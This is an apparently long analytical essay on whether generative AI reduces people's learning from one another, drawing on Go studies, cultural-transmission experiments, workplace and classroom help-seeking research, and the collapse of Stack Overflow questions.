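*The dynamics of cultural systems* argues that people have less control over how generative AI filters information than they had over a calculator, and that generative AI also writes new content. It leaves open how this will affect cultural diversity. Control over content affects what people end up believing, but it is weak evidence of whether they still ask one another. That depends more on which questions they take to chatbots. If people mostly use chatbots for things they would otherwise have typed into a search engine, premise 3 is false.

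### Where the argument could fail

People ask questions for social reasons as well as to get answers. A new employee may ask where the printer is because she wants to meet someone. People who answer have their own motives, and benarmus lists belonging, reputation and a sincere wish to teach. If people mainly want company, answers on demand will remove few of these exchanges. But a question is also an excuse to start talking, and that excuse weakens once everyone knows that a chatbot could have answered the question. Researchers could test premise 1 by sorting the questions people ask one another by purpose and recording which kinds disappear after AI arrives.

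Premise 2 is convincing for general questions but much less so for questions that depend on local knowledge. A colleague who knows the client may answer in five words a question that would take two paragraphs to explain to a chatbot. The user may then have to check the chatbot's reply, and Ghosh and colleagues note that anyone who wants to contest it must do so alone. A fair test would measure how embarrassed people felt and how long they took to get from their first question to a decision they were willing to act on, including any checking.

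Even if both of these premises hold, people may not ask one another less, because the number of questions isn't fixed. Someone who gets quick answers may attempt harder projects and run into problems that only an experienced person can solve. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan told TIME that some people use AI to rehearse, "trying to get the words right before they risk the relationship". A shy trainee who would otherwise have kept quiet might practise a question this way and then ask it. To settle premise 3, researchers need to count the questions people ask one another in groups with AI and in similar groups without it.

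The by-products in premise 4 may always have been small. Many questions go by private message, where nobody else sees them, and an expert learns little from hearing the same question for the tenth time. The user can also repeat a chatbot's answer to friends. Researchers could count how many other people in an office can do a task a month after someone asks a colleague how to do it, and compare that with the number after someone asks a chatbot.

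The sharpest disagreement is over premise 5. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes these models as a way for people to use what others have accumulated, which would make a chatbot a new channel for passing on knowledge. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree with Simons that intelligence is social, but they expect AI itself to become "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. AI products also don't have to answer in private. An employer could post every question and reply in a channel all staff can read. An experiment could give some teams a private chatbot and others the same chatbot with a shared record. If the teams with the shared record kept the by-products, the private format would be the problem, and companies can change that.

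Premise 6 depends on how large the gains and losses are. Suppose that when the man asks his neighbour, he learns 5 units of something useful and the people around him learn 4 between them. A chatbot that is exactly as good as the neighbour also teaches him 5, but it teaches the others nothing. The group's total falls from 9 to 5, and he would still choose the chatbot because it saved him a trip. If the chatbot taught him 10, the group would come out ahead. In general, the group learns less when

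*s* > *a* − *p*

where *s* is what others learn when he asks a person, *a* is what he learns from the AI and *p* is what he learns from the person. The danger is therefore greatest where AI is about as good as a knowledgeable friend and merely easier to reach. The sum leaves out later effects, such as the one in MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), where people add to a common stock of knowledge as they learn, so that less learning now leaves less for others to draw on.

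Whether generative AI weakens these exchanges also depends on the period used for comparison. benarmus describes the internet's open forums as a thirty-year anomaly, after centuries in which most authoritative knowledge came from a small elite. Members of a group could learn less from one another than they did in 2015 but still more than they did in 1985.

Many experiments would miss this loss. Suppose a firm gives a chatbot to half the staff in one office, and those people stop asking questions aloud. The other half then lose what they would have overheard. Comparing the two halves would make the chatbot look better than it is, because the people without it have become worse off too. To test premise 6, researchers must compare whole offices, classes or forums and assess everyone in them, including people who never use AI and newcomers who arrive after the change.

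## The case that AI carries cultural learning on

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think a chatbot connects people, whereas the critics think it comes between them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, they class large models with print, markets and bureaucracies as inventions that let people use what others know.

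### Consulting many authors at once

Farrell and colleagues think a language model both passes on what people wrote, as print and internet search do, and condenses what many people know into a form that others can act on, as markets and bureaucracies do. In a market, as the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out, a manufacturer who buys tin doesn't need to know why it has become scarce, because the higher price is reason enough to use less. A language model, in their view, summarises written culture, losing detail as it does so, and lets people rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

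Their example is someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. The model learned from letters that other people wrote, and the company paid workers to rate its replies, which steered it towards the better ones. The applicant is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Similarly, a reply about kidney beans may draw on cookbook authors, food-safety officials and people who described online how ill the beans had made them.

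On this view, the man who asks a chatbot about his beans is still learning from other people, and from far more of them than live in his building. But the learning goes only one way, as it does with a cookbook, so the theory accounts better for what he learns than for what others no longer learn from him.

Farrell and his co-authors warn that models may flatten culture, as the sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would, because they are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data. As one remedy, they suggest having models with different perspectives debate each other. They also worry about who gets paid. Writers and distributors need each other, but each profits when the other is paid less, and a few companies own the models. People who rely on summaries can also miss what was left out. Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, central banks watched a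 few key figures and paid little attention to housing. The paper's claims about what models can't do have become outdated faster than its account of where their answers come from.

### Variation, transmission and selection

That account fits less well when a machine has learned nothing from people. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues offer a broader framework. They use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines pass on or generate, and they argue that AI acts on variation, transmission and selection at once.

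An image generator adds to cultural variation when it combines an avocado with an armchair, and a chatbot contributes to transmission. A recommender system affects selection, or which things spread and which die out, when it offers someone a film because people with similar tastes liked it. It also affects transmission when it suggests whom to follow. Culture can change quickly when variation, transmission and selection shift together, as they did in Europe between 1300 and 1600 with the arrival of gunpowder from China, the printing press and a new taste for classical ideas.

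A machine may discover something that people could not have learned from their neighbours. The critics' argument is mostly about transmission and leaves out this possible gain.

### What Go players learned from machines

The best evidence of such a gain comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo had begun by copying human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and became stronger than AlphaGo by playing against itself, so a person who studies its moves isn't learning from human players even indirectly. From 2017, players could run superhuman Go programs on their own computers.

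Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. Scores barely rose for 66 years, then climbed sharply after 2016 and 2017.

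The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. After superhuman AI arrived, players made this move earlier, and it put them at less of a disadvantage. Before that, new moves had scored about 0.61 points below familiar ones. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and new moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

Players may have improved partly by memorising the machine's answers, but memory can't explain all of the gain. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Play also improved between the 21st and 50th moves, although by the 21st move 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the machine's preferred moves, when a memorised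 sequence would not have helped.

The size of the gain is open to dispute. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who practises with AI, interprets the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* as showing a minimal effect on human performance. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move sounds small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would total about 18 percentage points if they simply added up. However, KataGo's percentages assume that players as strong as KataGo will finish the game, and two humans often have more than a hundred moves left in which to lose that lead.

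The timing suggests that players needed more than the shock of Lee's defeat. The essayist Karlsson notes that the improvement began about 18 months after it, around the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program. Players used it to build tools that showed how the program evaluated its moves. Another change in Go started earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. When this interdependence is strong, a move in one corner can decide a fight elsewhere. Professionals now sustain more of it than they did in the 1980s, but the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. The rise peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues credit early programs with starting it, though by then players could also learn from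 online servers and large digital archives.

Players also became more alike in one part of the game. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied standard corner patterns (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For years the four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total, but their share then rose to as much as 37%. The strongest players changed most. The program shows which move is better but not why, and Choi and colleagues think working out the reason takes great skill.

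Novelty can rise while variety falls, because a few popular corner patterns can combine into whole-board positions that nobody has seen. The result also depends on which moves one counts. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) tracked the first two moves of 118,348 games since 1600 and found that variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo. Variety rose moderately when superhuman AI arrived, and the disruption soon passed. Go players also deferred to authority before AI. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move, and professionals stopped playing it.

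The top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, spends more than ten hours a day with AI and picks its suggested move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). In July 2026 he lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). He had a two-stone handicap, which Lantz compares to roughly one extra move at the start (*go lives*).

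*알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee Sedol calls the gap between himself and Shin "the difference between heaven and earth" and says Go has proved that people improve faster the more they study AI. He also thinks the game has lost something, and told MIT Technology Review, "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted on a chess forum by towforce, 2026).

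None of these studies measured how often players consult one another. Beheim mentions that strong players usually go over a game together after it ends. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* discusses the recollections of a player who lived at her teacher's home as a pupil and studied there with other pupils. It lists demand for professional teaching among the things AI has affected. Go players may have become better but more solitary, which wouldn't be visible in a record of their moves.

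### Passing on a strategy after the machine has gone

Professional Go players still study with AI every day, so their play can't show whether people would keep an AI's discovery after losing access to the AI. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* by removing the AI.

In one experiment, 1,155 people recruited online each made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. A cautious player could avoid losses and collect up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach a level where each move could earn 400, for a total of up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

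Each group had five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three members of the first generation were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks. Another 15 groups contained only people. All players in later generations were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new networks for the next generation to watch. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

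Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the better strategy, and four others then learned it. In the groups that began with machines, people in the next generation always learned it, and in 9 of the 15 groups it lasted to the end. By then the players were learning from people who had learned from other people. In each generation, about 30–50% of players could explain in writing that accepting losses was worthwhile.

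The other six groups lost the strategy even though it earned more, which is the kind of accident Henrich's model predicts when few people are learning a skill. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if people would seldom find it themselves, can learn it easily and can see that it works better. Perhaps few discoveries meet all three conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies unaided and couldn't pass on the most complicated ones. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not met the conditions so far, because scientists use its results without having gained new intuitions from it.

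The experiment also gave people a reason to remember that chatbot users often lack, since they couldn't go back and ask the machine.

### How far the example of writing reaches

People who defend AI often point out that writing alarmed people too. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers a king writing as an aid to memory. The king objects that it will "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls" (translation quoted in Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think*, 2025). He expects people to rely on written marks instead of their own memories, and to seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that written words seem intelligent, but a reader who questions them only gets the same words again.

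The king was partly right, since few literate people today can recite thousands of lines of verse, and the Yugoslav singers who learned from songbooks lost the art of composing as they sang. But *The dynamics of cultural systems* reports that writing also preserved stories more faithfully and made pronunciation more stable, and it describes how writing developed together with schools and bureaucracies. Written records also revealed changes such as the one in the Gonja story about the founder's sons.

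This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of a general mental decline, but it is a much weaker guide to whether people will keep turning to one another. Socrates complained that writing couldn't answer questions. Scrolls therefore left readers' questions for other people to answer, as textbooks and search engines later did. A chatbot can answer them itself, which removes one of the reasons readers had to seek out other people.

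Writing also spread slowly. Most of the world's adults couldn't read until well into the twentieth century, whereas ChatGPT reached its present audience in about four years. Farrell and colleagues point out that people worked for a long time to establish the editing, peer review and libel law that limited the harm print could do, and had to keep revising them. Print succeeded partly because of that work, so its success doesn't show that a new technology will turn out well if left alone.

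### When a tool prompts effort and contact

A middle view between the critics and the defenders is that the outcome depends on whether a tool replaces people's effort and contact or prompts more of both. Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, comes close to this view in comments to Nautilus. He studies cognitive offloading, the use of outside aids such as notepads or chatbots to reduce mental load. He has found that offloading can free people to remember other things, and he considers the evidence for "digital dementia" extremely weak. But he advises people to find out how well they manage without a tool before they rely on it.

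Gilbert focuses mainly on individual minds. Farrell and his co-authors extend the condition to groups, because they expect the effects of large models to depend on how people design them and what institutions develop around them.

Go is one example of how the condition might be met. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so a professional who has studied with one must still play unaided, against an opponent who will exploit any move he doesn't understand. The program gives no reasons for its moves, so he also has to work those out, alone or with friends. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter can send it without understanding why it is good. An AI tutor that makes pupils try first might meet the condition, as might AI suggestions that help customer-support agents learn to work without them. Economists have built the same distinction into models.

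Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, reject this view of today's chatbots. Guest calls the chatbots "actively harmful". Van Rooij describes a downward spiral in which people who let a chatbot read, write or code for them lose practice and then can no longer spot its mistakes. Gilbert could accept that this happens to people who stop practising, but the two sides differ over how many people will stop. Gilbert doubts that anyone can run a proper long-term trial, because it would be hard to find people who have never used the technology and unethical to keep it from them. Shorter studies can still test the conditional view if researchers decide beforehand which tools they expect to prompt effort and which they expect to replace it. Otherwise they could explain any result by saying that people had used the tool well or badly.

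## Whether people turn to one another less

The critics' argument fails if people still ask one another as often as before. Researchers have recorded a fall in contact in two places, a university programming course and a large group of programmers on GitHub, a site where people work on code together. The course had no comparison group, and the GitHub study counted collaborators, not questions. The largest experiment in ordinary offices found no fall in meetings or email replies. Most of the other evidence comes from what people remember or what they say they would do.

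### What students describe

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Eight of them used AI every day and two never did. Thirteen described help from other students as now coming through AI. One of the two who avoided AI said that when she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another student said she put her friends' questions into ChatGPT and sent back the answers, and they thanked her warmly. A third said that anyone who admitted to struggling would probably hear "just ChatGPT that instead".

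Counting questions would miss the first two cases, because the students still ask and their friends still reply. But a friend who forwards an answer without reading it doesn't learn what confused the student, and the student doesn't find out how the friend would have solved the problem.

Eleven students had noticed changes in their wider community, such as more isolation. One said that every class used to have a busy group on the chat platform Discord, and that the groups still existed but hardly anyone talked in them. Another used to browse class forums to see what other people had asked, but stopped once she was using ChatGPT more. She had been learning from questions she never thought to ask, which is the kind of by-product the critics worry about losing. One student said it was comforting to struggle through an assignment with a friend, but that he and his friends no longer asked each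 other about problems ChatGPT could solve. But two students said AI saved them from spending hours stuck.

Interviews like these are good at showing how a change might happen. Few researchers would have thought to look for forwarded answers if students hadn't mentioned them. But the interviews can't show how common the change is or how much of it AI caused. The interviewers asked students directly how AI had affected their dealings with classmates, which could lead them to blame AI for a quiet Discord group. A fourth-year student in 2024 may also have started university during the pandemic, when an online chat was the only place to meet. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and say nobody has yet confirmed them with other data.

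Surveys suggest a smaller change. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, Hou and MacNeil (2024) found that students were adopting AI quickly but had not fully replaced older sources of help with it, and that their choice depended on the task. A later survey from the same research group, *The Evolving Usage of GenAI by Computing Students* (2024), found that students relied slightly less on classmates and instructors than before and turned to them less regularly.

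### Forum posts and office hours

A programming course at Virginia Tech has better evidence, because its staff counted. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, published the number of posts on the course's online forum and the number of visits to office hours, when students can drop in on an instructor or teaching assistant. Dividing by enrolment gives these rates:

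| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | not recorded |
| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.0 | not recorded |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Forum posts fell by about two-thirds between autumn 2023 and spring 2025, and office-hour visits fell by half in the year to spring 2025. The forum declined first, and one student's advice to newcomers may explain why. The student suggested using the forum for quick clarifications, which a chatbot can easily provide, and office hours for questions about design.

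Most of the decline happened before autumn 2025, while the course still prohibited students from using AI. That autumn the instructors permitted it, explained how language models work, and moved a fifth of the course grade from programming assignments to supervised tests. Visits per student then rose by about a quarter. Much of the rise probably came from students who wanted to look through their marked tests, which they could only do in office hours. Ellis and colleagues think some of these students also learned that asking for help in person was useful. If so, a course can restore some contact by giving students a reason to come.

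Ellis and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the earlier fall, because they had no control group. Forum use can fall sharply without chatbots. *Student Usage of Q&A Forums* (2023) compares two years of an introductory programming course with the same instructors and content. Students asked 4,404 questions in 2020 and 3,218 in 2021, although the number of forum users grew from 454 to 683. Questions per user therefore fell by about half, from 9.7 to 4.7, a year before ChatGPT existed. The pandemic may have pushed up the 2020 figure.

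Six computing instructors elsewhere also reported fewer visits to office hours, according to *To Police or to Guide* (2026). One added that more of the students who did come brought code they couldn't explain. Another suspected that students who rely on chatbots instead of working through a problem themselves may not understand it well enough to know what to ask. If this is common, some of the questions that students used to bring to staff now go unasked, rather than going to a chatbot.

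### What office workers say they would do

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, used imaginary situations in an experiment on how AI affects help-seeking at work. They recruited 248 American knowledge workers online. Each read up to ten short descriptions of a working day in which they had to prepare one part of a presentation while a colleague prepared another. In one or two descriptions they did the task unaided, and in the rest they used an AI assistant. The participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use the colleague's feedback, which produced 2,444 usable ratings.

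Intended help-seeking was 0.24 points lower on average when the description included AI. The difference depended on the task:

- For brainstorming new products, it was 0.41 points.
- For proofing, which meant improving a draft, it was 0.26 points.
- For assurance, or checking whether one's view of a past project was reasonable, it was 0.17 points, which could be chance.
- For searching for competitors' recent products, it was 0.12 points, which could also be chance.

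People were already the least inclined to involve a colleague in a search, with or without AI, which may explain why searching did not show the largest fall even though chatbots are good at looking things up. One participant said, "I'm a resourceful employee." This fits the idea that people were already using search engines for many factual questions and going to one another with questions that need a conversation. Brainstorming is one task that needs a conversation, and some participants now thought AI would do it better than their coworkers.

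Privacy mattered more than any other aspect of how people used the AI. Help-seeking ratings were about 0.31 points lower when the worker used it privately than when colleagues could see the conversation in a shared workspace. About half the AI descriptions involved private use and half shared use, so help-seeking would be roughly 0.39 points lower with private use than without AI, and only about 0.09 points lower with shared use. Whether the AI assisted with the task or took it over made no significant difference, nor did whether it could read the company's documents.

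Participants said a shared conversation saved them from explaining the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried to solve it. These answers support the suggestion that much of the harm comes from people using AI in private. But a shared workspace also makes it easy, as Chow and colleagues point out, to tag a colleague at the end of a long exchange with an AI and leave them to work out what the question is.

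The paper also concludes, on weak evidence, that the relationships of junior staff are more vulnerable than those of managers. Junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on help-seeking, but the comparison included only 21 managers and used only the descriptions with AI. Managers may be more willing to ask for help whether or not they use AI.

All of these results concern what people intend to do in an imagined office. Participants saw work with and without AI side by side, with icons and highlighting marking the differences, so many could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. Everyone in the sample used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers screened out people who distrusted it, so the results may not apply to people who use it reluctantly. Average ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale for every task, and even with AI, most of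 these workers leaned towards involving their colleague.

Chow and colleagues cite other research that points the same way, but it doesn't fill the gap. Neither of the classroom studies they cite, the interviews by Hou and colleagues and the 2024 paper on students' preferences, recorded what students did. Chow and colleagues also describe a survey of service employees in China by Yu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in which people who worked more with AI sought less help. Yu and colleagues attribute this to employees feeling that they already had what they needed to do the job. This is plausible, but people who feel capable may also be more likely to take up AI, and it's hard to distinguish the two explanations from a survey.

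### What software recorded

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. It used office software's records of what people did, which don't depend on memory or good intentions. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

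People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. But they replied to about as many email conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and spent as long in meetings. The estimates make a fall in replies of more than about 6% unlikely. These workers seem to have become faster at email without withdrawing from their colleagues.

Still, Copilot could have replaced some questions without affecting either measure. Dillon and colleagues couldn't read the messages, so they couldn't tell requests for advice from other messages, and the software didn't record questions asked in person. The control group could also use ChatGPT. The typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, too few for a team to change its habits. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference in teams where more people had it, but even in those teams, only 37%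 of people had it on average.

In a survey described in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90% of developers said that generative AI had not changed how often they met or how many work emails they wrote. This was true of both frequent and infrequent users. Developers also reported spending less time searching for information, which suggests that AI was often replacing a search engine.

The strongest evidence that people turn to one another less comes from GitHub. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Hoffmann and colleagues followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub gave developers on one side of a cut-off in an internal ranking free access to its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Developers just either side of the cut-off should be similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the assistant. Those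 with access did more coding and less project management, and their number of collaborators fell by 79.3%.

This is good evidence that AI can lead people to work more independently, but weaker evidence that they ask for help less often. Two people can collaborate on a project without either teaching the other anything, and much project management is routine coordination. The developers with Copilot also became active in about 15 additional projects, where they may have come across other people's methods.

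Other studies of programmers differ on whether automation reduces contact between them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites one in which projects that adopted Copilot received more code but needed more time to coordinate how to fit it in. When AI makes contributions easier to produce, somebody still has to check them and reply. The same paper cites a 2022 study of simple bots that review code by fixed rules. Projects that adopted these bots accepted more contributions, but their maintainers and contributors communicated less, so automation was already reducing this kind of contact before generative AI arrived.

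The records from offices and GitHub end in 2024, when AI assistants were weaker and fewer people had them at work. By 2026, 30% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a week, according to Gallup figures quoted by Chow and colleagues. None of these studies counted the questions that colleagues ask one another, so people in ordinary workplaces may have begun asking each other fewer questions since 2024 without anyone measuring the change.

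### Interruptions, favours and the wish for company

Even if studies found that people ask one another fewer questions, some of the lost questions would be ones nobody misses. Management researchers use the term "collaborative overload" for when requests for help leave employees exhausted and short of time for their own work. An experienced colleague who no longer has to explain the expenses form every week is interrupted less and loses nothing. People were discouraging lazy questions long before chatbots. They used the website Let Me Google That For You to embarrass anyone who asked something a search would answer, and now they say "just ChatGPT that". But beginners often can't tell which of their questions are lazy.

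Asking a person for help also creates a debt. Chow and colleagues describe a study by Zhai and Qu, which found that employees felt less indebted and more independent after getting help from AI than from a colleague, and that this made them more likely to go back to the AI. If such debts lead people to return favours, as the critics argue, then people who turn to AI instead lose a reason to help one another.

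AI might also make people want more contact. Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, argue that working with a machine leaves people with too little company, and that some respond by reaching out. In spring 2021 they surveyed 166 engineers at a Taiwanese biomedical company over three weeks. The more the engineers worked with AI, the stronger their need for company, and coworkers rated those who felt this need as more helpful. Engineers who used AI more also felt lonelier, but loneliness was linked to drinking and insomnia after work and had no clear link to helping.

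Tang and colleagues then ran a three-day experiment at an Indonesian property firm, telling some consultants to use AI as much as possible and others to avoid it. The consultants who used AI reported more loneliness and a greater need for company. Again, it was the need for company that was associated with giving coworkers more help.

These were older AI systems that did jobs such as estimating property prices. Chatbots can hold a conversation, so they might satisfy some of the need for company and weaken the effect. The overall link was also weak. Among the Taiwanese engineers, those who used AI more were not noticeably more helpful overall, and they were in touch with coworkers about as often as everyone else. The study also measured giving help, whereas the critics are mainly concerned with whether people ask for it. An employee who takes her own questions to a machine may still offer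 to help a colleague, but the colleague then has to admit to needing help.

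## Whether shared stores of knowledge shrink

On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, programmers posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026. Nobody has counted the questions that colleagues ask one another in person. Wikipedia's readership has also fallen, though by a much smaller share, and its volunteers continue to write and correct articles.

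### How strangers write a public answer

Suppose a programmer can't get her code to read the dates in a spreadsheet. She posts the code on Stack Overflow and tags it "python" so that people who know the subject will see it. Several strangers suggest different solutions. She marks the one that worked, and other readers vote each answer up or down. Someone points out that the most popular answer fails for dates before 1970, and its author fixes it. The page stays online, so a programmer with the same problem five years later can find the corrected answer through a search engine.

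Anyone with an internet connection can read an exchange on Stack Overflow, whereas only the people present hear a conversation in a kitchen. Votes don't guarantee that the answers are good. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) cites research that found insecure code in a substantial number of answers. But a reader who spots a flaw can warn later readers on the same page.

The site still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). But the archive has almost stopped growing, and because programming tools keep changing, its answers will gradually go out of date if nobody updates them.

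### The first six months after ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) provided the first strong evidence that chatbots were drawing people away from Q&A sites, in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. To estimate how much of the drop ChatGPT caused, they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to use it. Two were for university and research mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

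The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow and subtracts the change on the other sites over the same weeks. The equation is

log(*posts*) = *α* + *λ* + *β* × *T* + *ε*

where *α* is a site's usual level of activity, *λ* is whatever affects all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday, and *ε* is random variation. *T* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so *β* captures the extra change on Stack Overflow. It came out at −0.163, which means a fall of 15% on average over the six months. The gap grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 it had reached about 25%.

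This estimate depends on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow would have kept moving in parallel with activity on the other sites. Nobody can observe that directly, but activity on the sites had moved similarly during 2022. The result also held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed for a different trend on each site and when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites. If people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too, the true effect was larger than 25%.

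Questions alone fell by 10% on average, but this fall could more easily be due to chance. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* used other methods and estimated that questions fell by 14% on average and by 28% by May 2023.

### From 207,204 questions a month to 1,442

The fall did not stop there. These are the yearly totals that PPC Land reported in August 2026 from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's own database:

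| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Other published figures differ from these. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* puts the fall in monthly questions since ChatGPT's launch at nearly 76%, whereas the database implies about 97% by December 2025. PPC Land itself says the monthly count had dropped below 50,000 by January 2026, which is true but misleading, since the database shows 2,910 for that month. Some smaller discrepancies arise because the Explorer leaves out questions that users or moderators have since deleted. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the fall since 2014 is probably a little steeper than it looks. The database totals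 do fit the site's downloadable archive, in which *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* counted about 1.2 million questions for the year to May 2023.

Stack Overflow was in decline long before ChatGPT, with new questions falling by 39% between 2016 and 2022. Some of that may have been due to success, since every good public answer saves later readers from asking. But strict moderation also drove people away. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. In 2018 the company admitted on its blog that the site wasn't very welcoming.

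Moderation is a poor explanation for the 92% fall in questions between 2022 and 2025, because it had already been strict for years. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 30 programming languages until November 2025, when the number of questions was about 80% lower than the earlier trend would have predicted. The fall was generally steeper for languages that people had asked about most before ChatGPT, such as Python, which a general dislike of moderators would not explain. Language models had more public text to learn from in those languages, so they could probably answer questions about them better.

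The two causes may also have reinforced each other, since people who expect their questions to be closed have another reason to ask an AI instead. It remains uncertain how much of the later collapse is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their comparison beyond May 2023 because language models had since improved at mathematics and people in Russia and China had gained access to good ones, leaving no unaffected sites to compare with.

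### Whether only routine questions disappeared

The loss would matter less if programmers had taken only their routine questions to chatbots, since the site already had answers to most of those. Early evidence seemed to show that they had. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before, which usually means the asker is combining tools in a way nobody has documented. According to Knowledge at Wharton, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

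Even in 2023, the pairs of tags on questions did not show that the site had lost only questions of little value, because a difficult problem can have a familiar pair and an easy one can have a new pair. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the votes that posts received, although the average should have risen if only low-value posts had disappeared. Experts as well as beginners were posting less.

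The rise in novel questions can't have lasted. Sharma and Li's percentages imply that people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions a month. In July 2026 they asked 1,442 questions of any kind, fewer than the monthly increase in novel questions three years earlier, so the number of novel questions must have fallen by more than 96%.

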